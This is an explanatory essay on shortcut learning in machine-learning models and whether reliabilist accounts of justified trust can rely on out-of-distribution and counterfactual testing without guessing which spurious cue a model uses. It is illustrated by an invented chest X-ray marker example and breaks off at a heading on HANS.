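# Does testing a model for robustness require a guess about which features it uses?

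## How can a model be right for the wrong reasons, and how is it tested?

A machine-learning model is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as the word "cow". Developers collect examples with the right answers attached, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match those answers. The developers don't write the rule that leads from input to output, so training can produce any rule that gives this match, including one they would reject if they saw it.

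The usual example is a model that can score well at recognizing cows by detecting grass, since cows stand on grass in most photographs. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses this case and many others to argue that a wide range of odd failures in machine learning share one source, shortcut learning.

A *feature* is any property of an input that a model's output can depend on, such as the colour of the background. A *spurious cue* is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not part of what the task is about, so the link may break elsewhere. For example, grass may predict cows in the training photos but not in photos taken on a beach. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue, such as "if the lower half of the picture is green, answer cow".

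An *in-distribution test* checks the model on held-out data, meaning examples that come from the same source as the training data but weren't used in training, such as a random tenth of the same photo collection. A *shift* is a difference between training conditions and the conditions of testing or use, such as a move from meadows to beaches. An *out-of-distribution test* uses data collected or altered to include a shift, such as photographs of cows on beaches. A *counterfactual test* changes one feature of an input, holds the rest fixed and checks whether the output changes, as when a tester cuts a cow out of its meadow and pastes it onto sand.

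In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, were always at the top left or bottom right. The network could classify these images by at least three rules: shape, number of white pixels, or position. All three also work on new images with the same layout, so testing on such images can't show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes to new positions, the network did no better than random guessing, which showed that it had learned position. It would have passed a test that changed only the size of the shapes.

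Larger models still have the problem. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that four leading models of the time kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy on six visual benchmarks when given the questions without the images.

### Three hospitals and two models

In an invented example, Hospital 1 has 1,000 chest X-rays that were not used in training, 500 from patients with pneumonia and 500 from patients without. Its technicians sometimes tape a small metal marker beside the patient, mostly on the ward with the sickest patients. The marker appears on 475 of the pneumonia X-rays and 25 of the others. Its presence or absence therefore matches the diagnosis on 950 X-rays, 475 with pneumonia and 475 without.

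Models A and B are each right 950 times, but A uses the lungs, while B ignores them and predicts pneumonia whenever it detects the marker. B misses 25 cases of pneumonia and raises 25 false alarms, and A could do the same. More films from hospital 1 would not help tell them apart, since even a hundred thousand would only measure their 95% accuracy more precisely.

Both models are then tested at two other hospitals. At hospital 2, where half the patients again have pneumonia, technicians place the marker without regard to how ill the patient is. Hospital 3 has a different X-ray machine and older patients, but its technicians place the marker the same way as those at hospital 1. In this example, A reads lungs equally well at all three hospitals.

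| Hospital | Marker agrees with diagnosis | Model A (lungs) | Model B (marker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, same source as the training data | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 2, different marking habit | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| 3, different machine and patients, same marking habit | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Testing on films from hospital 2 reveals B's flaw. Hospital 3 is just as much an out-of-distribution test, with new equipment and a new population, but B scores very well there. A developer who had only the films from hospitals 1 and 3 would see excellent scores for both models at both hospitals and have no reason to prefer either model.

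The models differ on the 50 films from hospital 1 where marker and diagnosis disagree. B gets all of them wrong, while A gets about 47 or 48 right if its mistakes have nothing to do with the marker. In-distribution accuracy, the single score over all the films, doesn't separate A from B, but a tester who sorted the same films by marker would see the difference. To do that, the tester must already think that the marker might matter. And if marker and diagnosis had agreed on all 1,000 films, sorting them would not have revealed a difference.

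The marker has a real counterpart. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals partly by a metal token on the scan.

### What makes a cue spurious

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from Darmstadt, gives several reasons why training might produce B. The training data consist of inputs and labels, with no explanation of what makes a label right. Training also tends towards whichever rule is easier to learn, and a bright piece of metal is easier to learn than a faint shadow on a lung. Sometimes the relevant features are noisy, so the spurious cue is the cleaner signal. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a large volume of data does not solve this, because even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

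Researchers agree less about what "spurious" means. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that the field still lacks a unified formal definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, coded 65 papers and found that few used the statistician's definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Most instead made a practical judgment that a correlation was bad because it was irrelevant to the task, because it would not carry over to new data, because a human would not use it, or because using it could harm someone. They also use the metal token as an example, and all four objections apply to it.

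These complaints do not always apply together, though. At hospital 3, one applies to the marker and another does not. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits an input into a core part and a spurious part. During training the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, and in deployment it carries none. By that definition, the marker is spurious for a model deployed at hospital 2 but not for one deployed at hospital 3, where it still predicts pneumonia. The Darmstadt survey instead calls any correlation between a feature and the answer spurious, however strong, if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. By that definition, the marker is spurious at every hospital.

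The second definition is more useful for testing a model, because the technicians at hospital 3 may change their habit next year, and B will then fail there too. But it requires a person to say what the task is about, which the data alone cannot settle. In the survey's example, a model sorts pictures of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. The water in the background is a spurious cue if the aim is to classify by the bird's body, but it is relevant if the aim is to classify by habitat, and the body is then irrelevant.

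### Models that differ only in their random seed

A and B are invented, but ordinary training can produce something close to such a pair. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known demonstration of this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, first released as a preprint in November 2020. They call a training pipeline *underspecified* when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test scores. They ran the same pipeline repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary details such as the model's starting values. They then put the resulting models through stress tests, their term for tests of behaviour beyond the ordinary held-out score.

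In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On coarsely pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, and the standard deviation was about twenty times as large, at 2.4 points. The drop in average accuracy shows that all the copies handle pixelation badly. The wider spread shows underspecification, because copies that performed almost identically on ordinary photographs differed on pixelated ones. Copies of BERT, an early language model, also had similar held-out scores, between 83.4% and 84.4%, but their results diverged on stress tests.

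Both models are now old, but later work has supported the finding and made it more precise. Differences between seeds might have come from the chance selection of test images, so Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 copies of a smaller ResNet and estimated how much they differed after removing the noise of a finite test set. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, one of the shifted sets. The variation on ImageNet-Sketch was still far smaller than D'Amour and colleagues found with pixelation, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the shift. Jordan could not explain why the effect appears.

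Two papers from this autumn found much larger gaps. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted one speech-recognition model six times, using a different random seed each time. The six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out recordings but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection, Common Voice. The version with the best held-out score did worst on Common Voice. Larger and more varied training data reduced the seed's effect on error gaps between groups of speakers but did not remove it.

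Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small networks similar to language models on statements about the positions of cities, again varying only the seed. They then trained each network to calculate angles between cities, using questions about either four cities in the Americas or four in the rest of the world. On questions that mixed the two groups, which were not in the training data, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. On the kind of question used in training, the median accuracy was 0.89, and networks that failed on mixed questions did as well as those that did better on them.

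Across models of many designs, accuracy on held-out data and accuracy on shifted data usually rise together, which researchers have often read as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the average can hide the reverse pattern. In one external set of chest X-rays, models with better held-out accuracy did worse on a subset that made up about three quarters of the images. The researchers used an optimiser to search for such subsets, so the fraction doesn't estimate how common shortcuts are, but they confirmed the pattern on models that the search had not used. Held-out accuracy therefore seems to be a fair guide to average performance under some shifts but a poor guide to which rule a particular model has learned.

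### Revealing, identifying and assuring

A developer learns from the pixelated photographs that 50 apparently equal models are unequal, but not which features account for the difference. People want at least three things from a test, and they are easy to confuse.

The most modest thing a test can do is reveal that something fails. Testing model B at Hospital 2 does this, even if nobody there has heard of the marker, as long as someone happens to try a hospital where the marking habit differs.

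Identifying the cue responsible takes more than a test at hospital 2, which may differ from hospital 1 in its machines, patients and record-keeping as well as its markers. Any of these differences could explain B's 50%. A counterfactual test can identify the cue. If the marker is erased from each of the 500 marked films at hospital 1 and nothing else is changed, B's answer flips from "pneumonia" to "healthy" all 500 times, while A's answers stay the same. D'Amour and colleagues make a similar distinction between tests on shifted data, which can show that a problem exists, and contrastive tests, which compare altered versions of one input and help to locate the problem. Animal psychologists know this procedure well. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences of colour, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly. The rats were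 smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell, which required someone to think of smell as a possible cue.

The most ambitious goal of testing is to give assurance that a model uses no spurious cue. Model A keeps its 95% at hospital 2, and its output does not change when the marker disappears, which is good evidence that it does not use the marker. But it might still rely on the patient's posture or the machine's exposure setting, if those were correlated with pneumonia in all the films tested. D'Amour and colleagues say that deciding whether a set of stress tests covers enough requires domain knowledge, which means someone has to supply a view of what could go wrong.

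Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. They answer that the remedy for shortcuts is better testing under changed conditions, without having to explain how the model works. Does choosing those tests require a guess about which cue the model uses? If so, what can a passed test show about the cues nobody guessed?

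## What does the reliabilist reply claim?

Philosophers worked out reliabilism decades before anyone applied it to machine learning. Alvin Goldman developed the best-known version, process reliabilism, in the 1970s. It holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, so eyesight in good light justifies beliefs but wishful thinking doesn't.

Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, explain reliabilism with an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. An expert birdwatcher and a novice see the same bird, and both correctly believe that it is a pink-spotted flycatcher. Only the expert's belief is justified, because the novice is guessing. Under reliabilism, the expert's belief is justified even though the expert couldn't describe the mental steps that led to it. Smart and colleagues then replace the expert with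 a trained bird classifier. Nobody can say which features of a photograph produce its answer, but if it names the right bird nearly every time, people are justified in believing it. Smart and colleagues think that most people who rely on machine learning already reason this way without having a name for it.

A process that is reliable in one environment can mislead in another. Dragonflies find water by looking for polarised light. This works well where there are no pools of oil, but oil polarises light far more than water does, so dragonflies land in it and get stuck. The dragonflies are the same in both places, so anyone who calls their method reliable has to specify the environment.

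### Computational reliabilism

The philosopher Juan Durán has done most to adapt Goldman's view to algorithms. He calls the result *computational reliabilism* in *Beyond Transparency* (2026). On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A system is reliable if most of its outputs are true or scientifically valid. The "system" includes both the program and the people who build, use and maintain it.

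By reliability, Durán means more than a good track record. He adopts William Alston's definition, on which a reliable method "would usually deliver favorable results over an appropriate range of cases". The word "would" matters for model B, the marker detector, which has an excellent record at hospital 1 but would do much worse over a range of cases that included hospital 2. Alston's definition correctly classifies B as unreliable only if the appropriate range includes hospitals with a different marking habit, and the definition doesn't specify whether it does.

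Nobody can observe directly what a model would do in cases that haven't come up, so Durán proposes that people look for *reliability indicators*. He sorts these into three types:

- **Technical performance** covers accuracy, error rates and tolerance to a change of domain, along with the practices that produce them, such as careful data collection and benchmarking. Out-of-distribution data belongs here.
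- **Computer-based scientific practice** covers the concepts, theories and expert knowledge that developers build into the algorithm.
- **Social construction of reliability** covers what happens once other people examine the outputs, for example when they try to replicate a result or check whether it fits what the field already knows.

His main positive example is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. It used search methods with a good track record and incorporated accepted knowledge about genes, diseases and drugs. After the announcement, other researchers warned that the drug could harm patients with weak immune systems, and the team accepted limits on where its results applied. The debate narrowed the range of cases in which people could call the system reliable.

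To use these indicators, a tester needs the outputs, something to compare them with, and information about how people built and used the system. The tester doesn't need the rule that the model learned. Durán leaves it out because modern algorithms have too many steps for any person to check, and because he thinks it is circular to justify an output by the functions that computed it. The second reason is less convincing for model B, since a doctor who could see that B responds only to the marker would have an excellent reason not to believe B's output. The available methods may or may not let anyone see this.

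Durán argues that high accuracy is not enough to justify believing a model's output. He discusses a 2016 study in which Wu and Zhang trained a neural network to sort more than 1,850 ID photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" by facial traits. The network was about 95% accurate. As a check, they reassigned the labels at random and retrained the network, and its accuracy fell to 48%. This suggests that the original photographs and labels contained some regularity for the network to learn, but it doesn't show what that regularity was. Durán says that Wu and Zhang had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal, however accurate the network, because nothing connected its categories to research on crime.

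That verdict is hard to reconcile with his own definition, under which a system is reliable if it is right most of the time. The best way to reconcile them is to treat the 95% as a measure of agreement with the labels in one set of photographs, which is weak evidence about criminality anywhere else. On that reading, the trouble with Wu and Zhang's network, as with model B, is that its score came from a narrow range of cases.

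### The challenge and the reply

A model that is right for the wrong reasons looks like a counterexample to reliabilism. A reliabilist who judges B by its record at hospital 1 must say that doctors there are justified in believing its outputs. Yet any doctor who learned how B works would stop using it. *Explanationists* conclude that justified reliance on a model requires some account of why its outputs are right, as well as good results. Grote makes a related point in *The Allure of Simplicity*, that opacity is a problem in medicine partly because it can stop people from making sure that a model will generalize to new patients.

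The reliabilist can reply that the doctors' mistake was to trust a narrow test. Put as an argument, the reply runs:

1. A shortcut matters only if it causes errors in use.
2. If a shortcut would cause errors in use, those errors will show up under suitable shifts.
3. So testing under suitable shifts is enough to deal with shortcuts, and nobody needs to explain how the model works.

The argument is valid. If its premises are true and a model passes under all the suitable shifts, then the model has no shortcut that matters. A hospital can reject B with just a test that reveals a failure, but it needs assurance to approve a model.

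The second premise depends on what "suitable" means. If it means "whichever shifts would expose the shortcut", the premise is true by definition but doesn't help a tester choose a hospital. If it means something a tester can check in advance, such as "data from another hospital with different equipment and different patients", the premise is false, because hospital 3 meets that description and B passes there. The reliabilist needs a meaning that a tester can act on before knowing the answer and that makes the premise true, or at least probable.

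Critics have also attacked the first premise. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that reliability, in the sense of a high proportion of correct outputs, isn't enough for knowledge. On this view, knowledge requires a belief formed for the right reasons and robust to error, so a model can provide it only if it uses the right features and keeps working across counterfactual scenarios. A doctor at hospital 1 who accepts one of B's correct diagnoses has a true belief from an accurate source, but B would have given the same diagnosis for a healthy patient with a marker. A reliabilist who follows Alston can accept much of this, since a method that fails in nearby cases isn't reliable in Alston's sense either. The two would still disagree about a model that uses an irrelevant feature but would never go wrong because of it. Vandenburgh would say that its users lack knowledge,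 while the first premise implies that they have nothing to worry about.

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, objected that counting errors doesn't measure how serious they are. If a face-recognition system with a superb record wrongly places one innocent person at a crime scene, that error may be reason enough to stop calling it reliable. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) answers part of this objection with a rule for telling bad luck from a fault. If the algorithm repeats the same serious error when someone runs it again independently under similar conditions, the error is probably systematic. Shortcuts cause errors of this kind, as B will miss the same unmarked pneumonia every time. The rule can therefore show that B has a fault, but not that the fault is its reliance on the marker, and it applies only after someone has noticed an error.

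Smart and colleagues object on moral grounds. They argue that in areas such as criminal justice, a reliable process may justify a belief without justifying the decision to act on it, and that people need to build human procedures around the model. This limit on reliability would apply even to a model with no shortcuts.

### Testing alone, or testing with expert knowledge?

The argument's conclusion has a strong and a weak version, and neither requires anyone to explain the model. On the *strong version*, testing alone is enough. Developers measure accuracy under many conditions and need no hypotheses about which features the model uses. On the *weak version*, testing is enough only when experts guide it, and their knowledge may include ideas about what the model could be picking up.

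The philosopher Sam Baron comes close to the strong version. In *Trust, Explainability and AI* (2025), he accepts that some kinds of trust require an explanation but argues that they are the wrong kinds to have towards AI. When people trust a friend to feed the cat, for instance, they may expect the friend to feel an obligation, which would be a mistake with a machine. For the kinds of trust that do suit AI, he argues, explainability isn't necessary. In a radio interview, Philosopher's Zone's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), he applied the same thought to mere reliance. Doctors can measure how accurate a diagnostic system is, and whether it stays accurate for patients in America, Australia or Europe, by comparing its outputs with the diseases people turn out to have. He also imagined an alien device, found in a field, that recommends recipes. If it keeps recommending recipes that its owner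 likes, the owner can rely on it, even if explaining it is impossible in principle.

The recipe device is an easy case because its owner tastes every dish and keeps using it in the same kitchen, so every use is also a test. A hospital that buys an X-ray model wants to know how well it will work on future patients, perhaps after the technicians have changed their habits. Baron's choice of countries is sensible for a medical test, but it assumes that geography might matter. If hospitals in all three countries put markers on the sickest patients, B would pass in each of them.

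Ning Fan replied to Baron in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness*. According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Baron thinks people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis, while Fan thinks opacity alone makes such trust inappropriate. Robertson finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows. For shortcuts, the argument depends on what counts as a "sound inductive basis", just as it depends on what counts as "suitable". Inferring future success from past success is sound only if the past cases resemble the future ones in the respects that affect the model, and a tester who has no idea what those respects are can't easily tell whether the cases are alike. Even if Baron is right that explanation is unnecessary in principle, Baron's view still needs an account of how anyone gets the inductive basis.

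*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), on military systems, contains a similar thought experiment. It describes an opaque system that people have tested "across myriad conditions" and that always works as intended, and argues that such a system could earn most kinds of trust. After all, people trust one another without seeing inside each other's heads. But because the example stipulates that the system always works, it doesn't help a tester decide which conditions to try or when to stop.

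Krishnan's (2020) argument in *Against Interpretability* is compatible with either version. She disputes the common assumption that machine learning has a "black box problem". She argues that people use "interpretability" without a precise meaning and usually want it for the sake of something else, such as justification or avoiding discrimination. She concludes that they should pursue those ends directly and treat interpretability as one possible means. This is a good reason not to demand an explanation for its own sake. But suspecting that B might be using the marker is much less than interpreting the model. It is a guess about one feature, which a radiographer could make without any access to the model, and Krishnan's argument gives no reason against using it to design a test.

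Durán holds a weak version. He calls technical performance necessary but insufficient, and he wants doctors, chemists and other specialists involved even if they have little idea how the software works. One of his examples shows why they might be needed. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues discussed a model that predicted the risk from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low risk. This was statistically accurate, but patients with different conditions receive different care, and physicians tend to assume that a risk score compares patients under the same care. Fresh data from hospitals with the same treatment policy would have confirmed the model's accuracy, so it took someone who knew about the treatment to see what was wrong with using the scores.

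Expertise also sets the limits of a claim of reliability. According to Durán, IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, had success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgment of local doctors. He concludes that such systems may be only locally reliable. In his 2025 paper, Durán argues that a face-recognition method validated on uncovered faces counts as reliable only where faces are uncovered. When people start wearing masks, its users should suspend judgment until someone restores the old conditions or changes the method. This advice is reasonable if the users know that covered faces are a problem, but users of model B who had never noticed the markers wouldn't know when to suspend judgment.

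Durán discusses shortcuts directly, citing a well-known classifier that mistook huskies for wolves because it relied on snow in the background. He treats this as an error that a reliabilist has to account for. He traces serious errors to reliability indicators that are inadequate for new conditions, incorrect from the start, or missing. Missing indicators are the hardest to deal with, and he admits that they involve a kind of ignorance that technical work alone has trouble addressing. For example, NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because the records listed her pets' medicines under her name. Durán says that an indicator sensitive to who actually takes a drug would have prevented the error. He proposes giving more weight to social scrutiny, so that doctors can check critical outputs against a patient's history and overrule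 the system. This could have helped the woman, but it would not have helped a tester foresee the problem with pet owners.

Smart and colleagues are closer to the weak version than their general account of reliabilism suggests. They say models are brittle outside their training data, so they want developers to restrict the domains in which they call a model reliable and to keep checking that it fits the population it serves. Developers can do this without an explanation of the model, but they need some idea of which differences matter to decide where a domain ends.

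### Being reliable and showing it

Suppose two doctors at hospital 2 use different X-ray models, one A and the other B, and neither has seen any test results. According to process reliabilism, the beliefs of the doctor using A are justified and those of the doctor using B are not, even though both have the same reasons for trusting their models. Philosophers call reliabilism *externalist* because it says that whether a belief is justified can depend on facts the believer has no access to. Smart and colleagues write that reliabilism does not require anyone to prove independently that the process is reliable.

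Showing both doctors the excellent scores from hospitals 1 and 3 does not change how reliable their models are. A is still reliable, and B is no better at hospital 2 than before. The scores change only what the doctors can say in defence of their models, and both can say the same thing. So a reliabilist can consistently hold that A produces justified beliefs while admitting that nobody has yet shown A to be reliable.

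The difficulty of choosing tests therefore doesn't refute reliabilism as a theory of what justification is. It is a problem for people who have to decide whether to use a model, because a hospital can't choose A over B based on a fact it doesn't know. The reliabilist reply to the problem of shortcuts, that testing is enough, is meant for those people, since testing is a way to find out whether a model is reliable.

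Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that computational reliabilism has to take their side of the problem seriously. They point out that an earlier version, published by Durán and Nico Formanek in 2018, already requires people to give reasons for thinking that a process is reliable. It therefore combines an external justification, the fact of reliability, with an internal one, the reasons available to the person assessing the system. A theory meant to guide responsible choices needs both, because people can judge whether a system is reliable only from the evidence they have.

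Schmidt and Blatt's main example is a robot that helps police and rescue workers explore places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. The robot draws a map of the radiation, but the map is designed for radiation from solid objects, and a contaminated laboratory may contain other sources. An officer who knows this can form accurate beliefs from a map that would mislead an untrained officer. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that reliability belongs to the person and the machine together, and that the required rate of true beliefs should be higher when errors are more dangerous.

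Most users can't make such an assessment themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. They say certifiers need a document they call a construction model, which lists the main parts of the system, the important design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. Full transparency may be impossible or too expensive, but without some basic information about the inner workings, a certifier has little idea what errors to look for. Schmidt and Blatt therefore think that reliabilism can't avoid questions of transparency altogether. This is a significant concession from people who want to improve the theory, and they make it because certifiers have to find possible errors, as testers do.

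A construction model would help with model B if it mentioned the markers. But developers who had never noticed the markers would leave them out, and a certifier who checked the document item by item would then approve B.

Reliabilists can explain what is wrong with that approval. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* applies the theory one level up, to whether a reliable process produced people's confidence that a system is trustworthy. A certifier who tests every X-ray model at hospitals 1 and 3 will approve both A and B. The verdict on A happens to be true, but the procedure can't distinguish a model that reads lungs from one that reads markers, so by the reliabilist's own standard it doesn't justify confidence that A doesn't use the marker. The certifier needs a procedure that would have caught B, and has to choose it without knowing that B uses the marker.

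## Does designing a targeted test require a guess about the cue?

A *targeted test* is an out-of-distribution or counterfactual test designed to expose reliance on a stated feature or kind of feature. Examples include erasing the marker from the films at hospital 1, and blacking out the edges of every film in case the model uses something there. By definition, a targeted test starts from some idea about the cue. It is less obvious how detailed that idea must be, and whether it has to be about the model at all.

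### Robust to what?

People often call a model "robust" without saying what it is robust to. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that robustness always relates one thing to another. On their definition, a target T is robust to a modifier M over a domain D, with tolerance α, if

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D.

T is whatever should stay stable, usually the model's accuracy in use. M is whatever changes, such as the technicians' marking habit, and D is the range of changes considered. The expression do(M = m) means setting M to the value m, rather than finding cases where M already has that value. The function d measures how much this changes T, and α is the largest change in T the user will accept.

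Model B answers "pneumonia" whenever it detects the marker. Let T be its accuracy, M the share of films on which marker and diagnosis agree, and α five percentage points. B's accuracy always equals M, which is 95% at hospital 1. If D runs from 90% to 100%, B's accuracy stays within five points of its value at hospital 1, so B is robust. If D also includes 50%, the value at hospital 2, B's accuracy can fall by 45 points, so B is not robust. If M is instead the make of the X-ray machine, B is robust over every make that shows the marker clearly.

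All three results are true of the same model, so "B is robust" has no definite meaning until someone specifies M and D. The reliabilist's argument had the same gap, since it relied on "suitable" shifts without specifying which shifts were suitable.

Freiesleben and Grote leave the choice of D to the user, who should ask what might change and what the worst case is. They think a universal domain makes little sense, because every model does badly under some conditions. Even model A, which relies on the lungs, would fail at a hospital whose films were too dark to show them. A tester therefore has to choose which changes to test, since no model would pass a test of robustness to everything.

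A tester can, however, name M without naming the cue. M could be "which hospital the films come from". A tester who collects films from twenty hospitals has chosen an M and a D without thinking about markers. Whether this exposes B depends on whether marking habits happen to vary among the twenty hospitals.

### Changing one thing and holding the rest fixed

Counterfactual tests require something more specific. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a formal definition of what it takes to pass one. Let f be the model and X its input. Let Z be some piece of information that shouldn't influence the output, and let X(z) be the input that would have resulted if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. The model is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

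f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, ignoring inputs that have zero probability. If Z is the presence of the marker, X(1) is a film with the marker and X(0) is the same patient's film without it. A gives the same answer to both films, and B doesn't.

The tester has to supply Z, because the definition takes it as given. Veitch and colleagues consider the alternative of listing every hidden variable behind a text, such as its topic, tone and quality of writing, and call this "a herculean task". The tester also has to produce X(z′), the altered input. Replacing "Mexican" with "Indian" in a restaurant review is easy, but changing how positive a whole review is while keeping everything else the same is much harder.

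Veitch and colleagues offer a way to avoid the second difficulty. They show that a counterfactually invariant model must satisfy a statistical condition that a tester can check in ordinary data, without altering any inputs. Where the answer affects the input, as a disease affects an X-ray, the model's output must be independent of Z among cases with the same right answer. At hospital 1, B answers "pneumonia" for all 475 pneumonia patients with a marker and for none of the 25 without one, so it fails. A answers "pneumonia" for about 95% of both groups, so it passes.

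This still requires someone to think of recording which films have markers. It also requires knowing how the data arose, because that determines which check is correct. In some other settings, the correct check is whether the output is independent of Z across all cases together. Model A would fail that check, because it answers "pneumonia" for about 90% of marked films and 10% of unmarked ones, since most of the marked patients really have pneumonia. A tester who used that check here would reject the good model. Passing the right check doesn't prove that a model is invariant, because Veitch and colleagues show that the trace is necessary for invariance but not sufficient.

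### What a tester may have to assume

"A guess about the cue" can mean several different things. A tester may need to assume an answer to any of these questions:

- Which cue does the model use? For example, the tester suspects the metal marker.
- What kind of cue does it use? The tester suspects something at the edge of the film, without knowing what.
- Which changes should leave the right answer unchanged? Erasing a marker doesn't cure anyone's pneumonia, so the diagnosis should stay the same.
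- Which conditions will occur in use? The tester expects the model to reach hospitals with other marking habits.

Only the first two are about the model. A tester can run a test at hospital 2 without either, but would then have no particular reason to choose it over hospital 3. Blacking out the edges of the films requires an idea of the kind of cue, but it would expose B even if the tester had never heard of markers. The result wouldn't show whether B had used the marker, a printed date or the patient's shoulder. Erasing only the marker would show whether B had used it. A vaguer guess is often enough to reveal a failure, but identifying the cue takes a more exact one. Tests that instead remove the legitimate information and check whether the model can still answer require an idea of where that information is.

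Every counterfactual test assumes that certain changes shouldn't change the right answer, and people can disagree about which ones. Suppose a model estimates patients' ages from their bones and uses age to help predict pneumonia. Doctors also consider age, and the link may hold at every hospital, but relying on it might lead to worse care for the young. Whether to include age in Z depends on which of the objections recorded by Bell and Wang the tester shares. A tester worried about harm would include it, and one worried only about whether the model will work at new hospitals might not.

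Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy model of restaurant reviews to argue that statistics can't settle the matter. Each review names either pizza or sushi and then describes it. A fraction (1 + α)/2 of pizza reviews are positive, as are (1 − α)/2 of sushi reviews, where α is unrelated to the tolerance above. If α is 0.8, 90% of pizza reviews and 10% of sushi reviews are positive. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive review, as does "delicious".

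The two correlations can look equally strong in the data, but they differ when someone edits a review. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" leaves the reviewer's opinion the same, while replacing "delicious" with "greasy" usually reverses it. We can also easily imagine a town where people prefer sushi, but not one where "delicious" is an insult. A person needs to know about food and English to see this. Eisenstein was replying to Gardner and colleagues, who proposed in 2021 that every simple correlation between a single word and the right answer is spurious. Under that proposal, "pizza" and "delicious" have the same status, so a tester can't use it to decide which one to worry about.

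The toy model also shows that a feature can matter even if it doesn't correlate with the answer by itself. Suppose half of the positive reviews say the food "is delicious" and half say it "isn't disappointing", while half of the negative reviews say it "is disappointing" and half say it "isn't delicious". Then neither "isn't" nor "delicious" predicts the answer alone, yet changing either one reverses the meaning. A tester who chose which words to test by checking each word's correlation would miss both. A tester could miss a spurious cue in the same way if it consisted of two marks on an X-ray that predicted pneumonia only in combination.

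Eisenstein concludes that people need domain knowledge to identify which correlations threaten a model's robustness. They need to know the task and how the world may change, which they can learn without looking inside the model. Eisenstein also describes stress tests as protection against *known* shifts.

### Why not try everything?

A tester could try to avoid guessing by changing every feature in turn. Suppose someone has described each X-ray by 20 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it has a marker, whether it came from a portable machine and whether the patient is lying down. Testing them one at a time takes only 20 changes per X-ray.

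But single changes can miss a cue. Suppose a model answers "pneumonia" if a film has either a marker or the printed word "portable", and the two always appear together in the available films. Erasing only one doesn't change the answer, because the other is still there, so the tester has to erase both. With 20 attributes, there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs to try. A model could also rely on three attributes, or seven, and covering every possibility means trying all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of values for each film. With 30 attributes, there are more than a billion combinations.

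Software testers can reduce the number of combinations by assuming that at most two attributes matter together. Eight well-chosen combinations are then enough to include every pair of values for any two of the 20 attributes at least once. But this depends on an assumption about the kind of rule the model uses. A computer could get through a million combinations anyway, at least for a small model and a few films. It is harder to create realistic films with each combination and know the right answer for each.

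Somebody also has to write the list of 20 attributes, and if the marker isn't on it, trying all 1,048,576 combinations won't reveal that the model relies on the marker. The only way to avoid a list is to vary the raw input. A 100-by-100-pixel black-and-white image has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Almost all of them look like static, so no doctor could say what the right diagnosis would be.

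More careful measurement still requires a list of features to test. In *Causally Estimating the Sensitivity of Neural NLP Models to Spurious Features*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021) compared how readily four language models learn different spurious features. They gave film reviews random labels, so that nothing in the text predicted the label, then added one artificial feature, such as doubled punctuation marks, to reviews with one of the two labels. They trained each model on these reviews and measured how much the feature helped it predict the labels. On average, the models were most sensitive to "leet" spelling, which replaces letters with similar-looking characters, and least sensitive to changes in spacing. This is a fair way to rank features, but the researchers had to choose which eight to rank.

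### HANS and its suspected shortcuts

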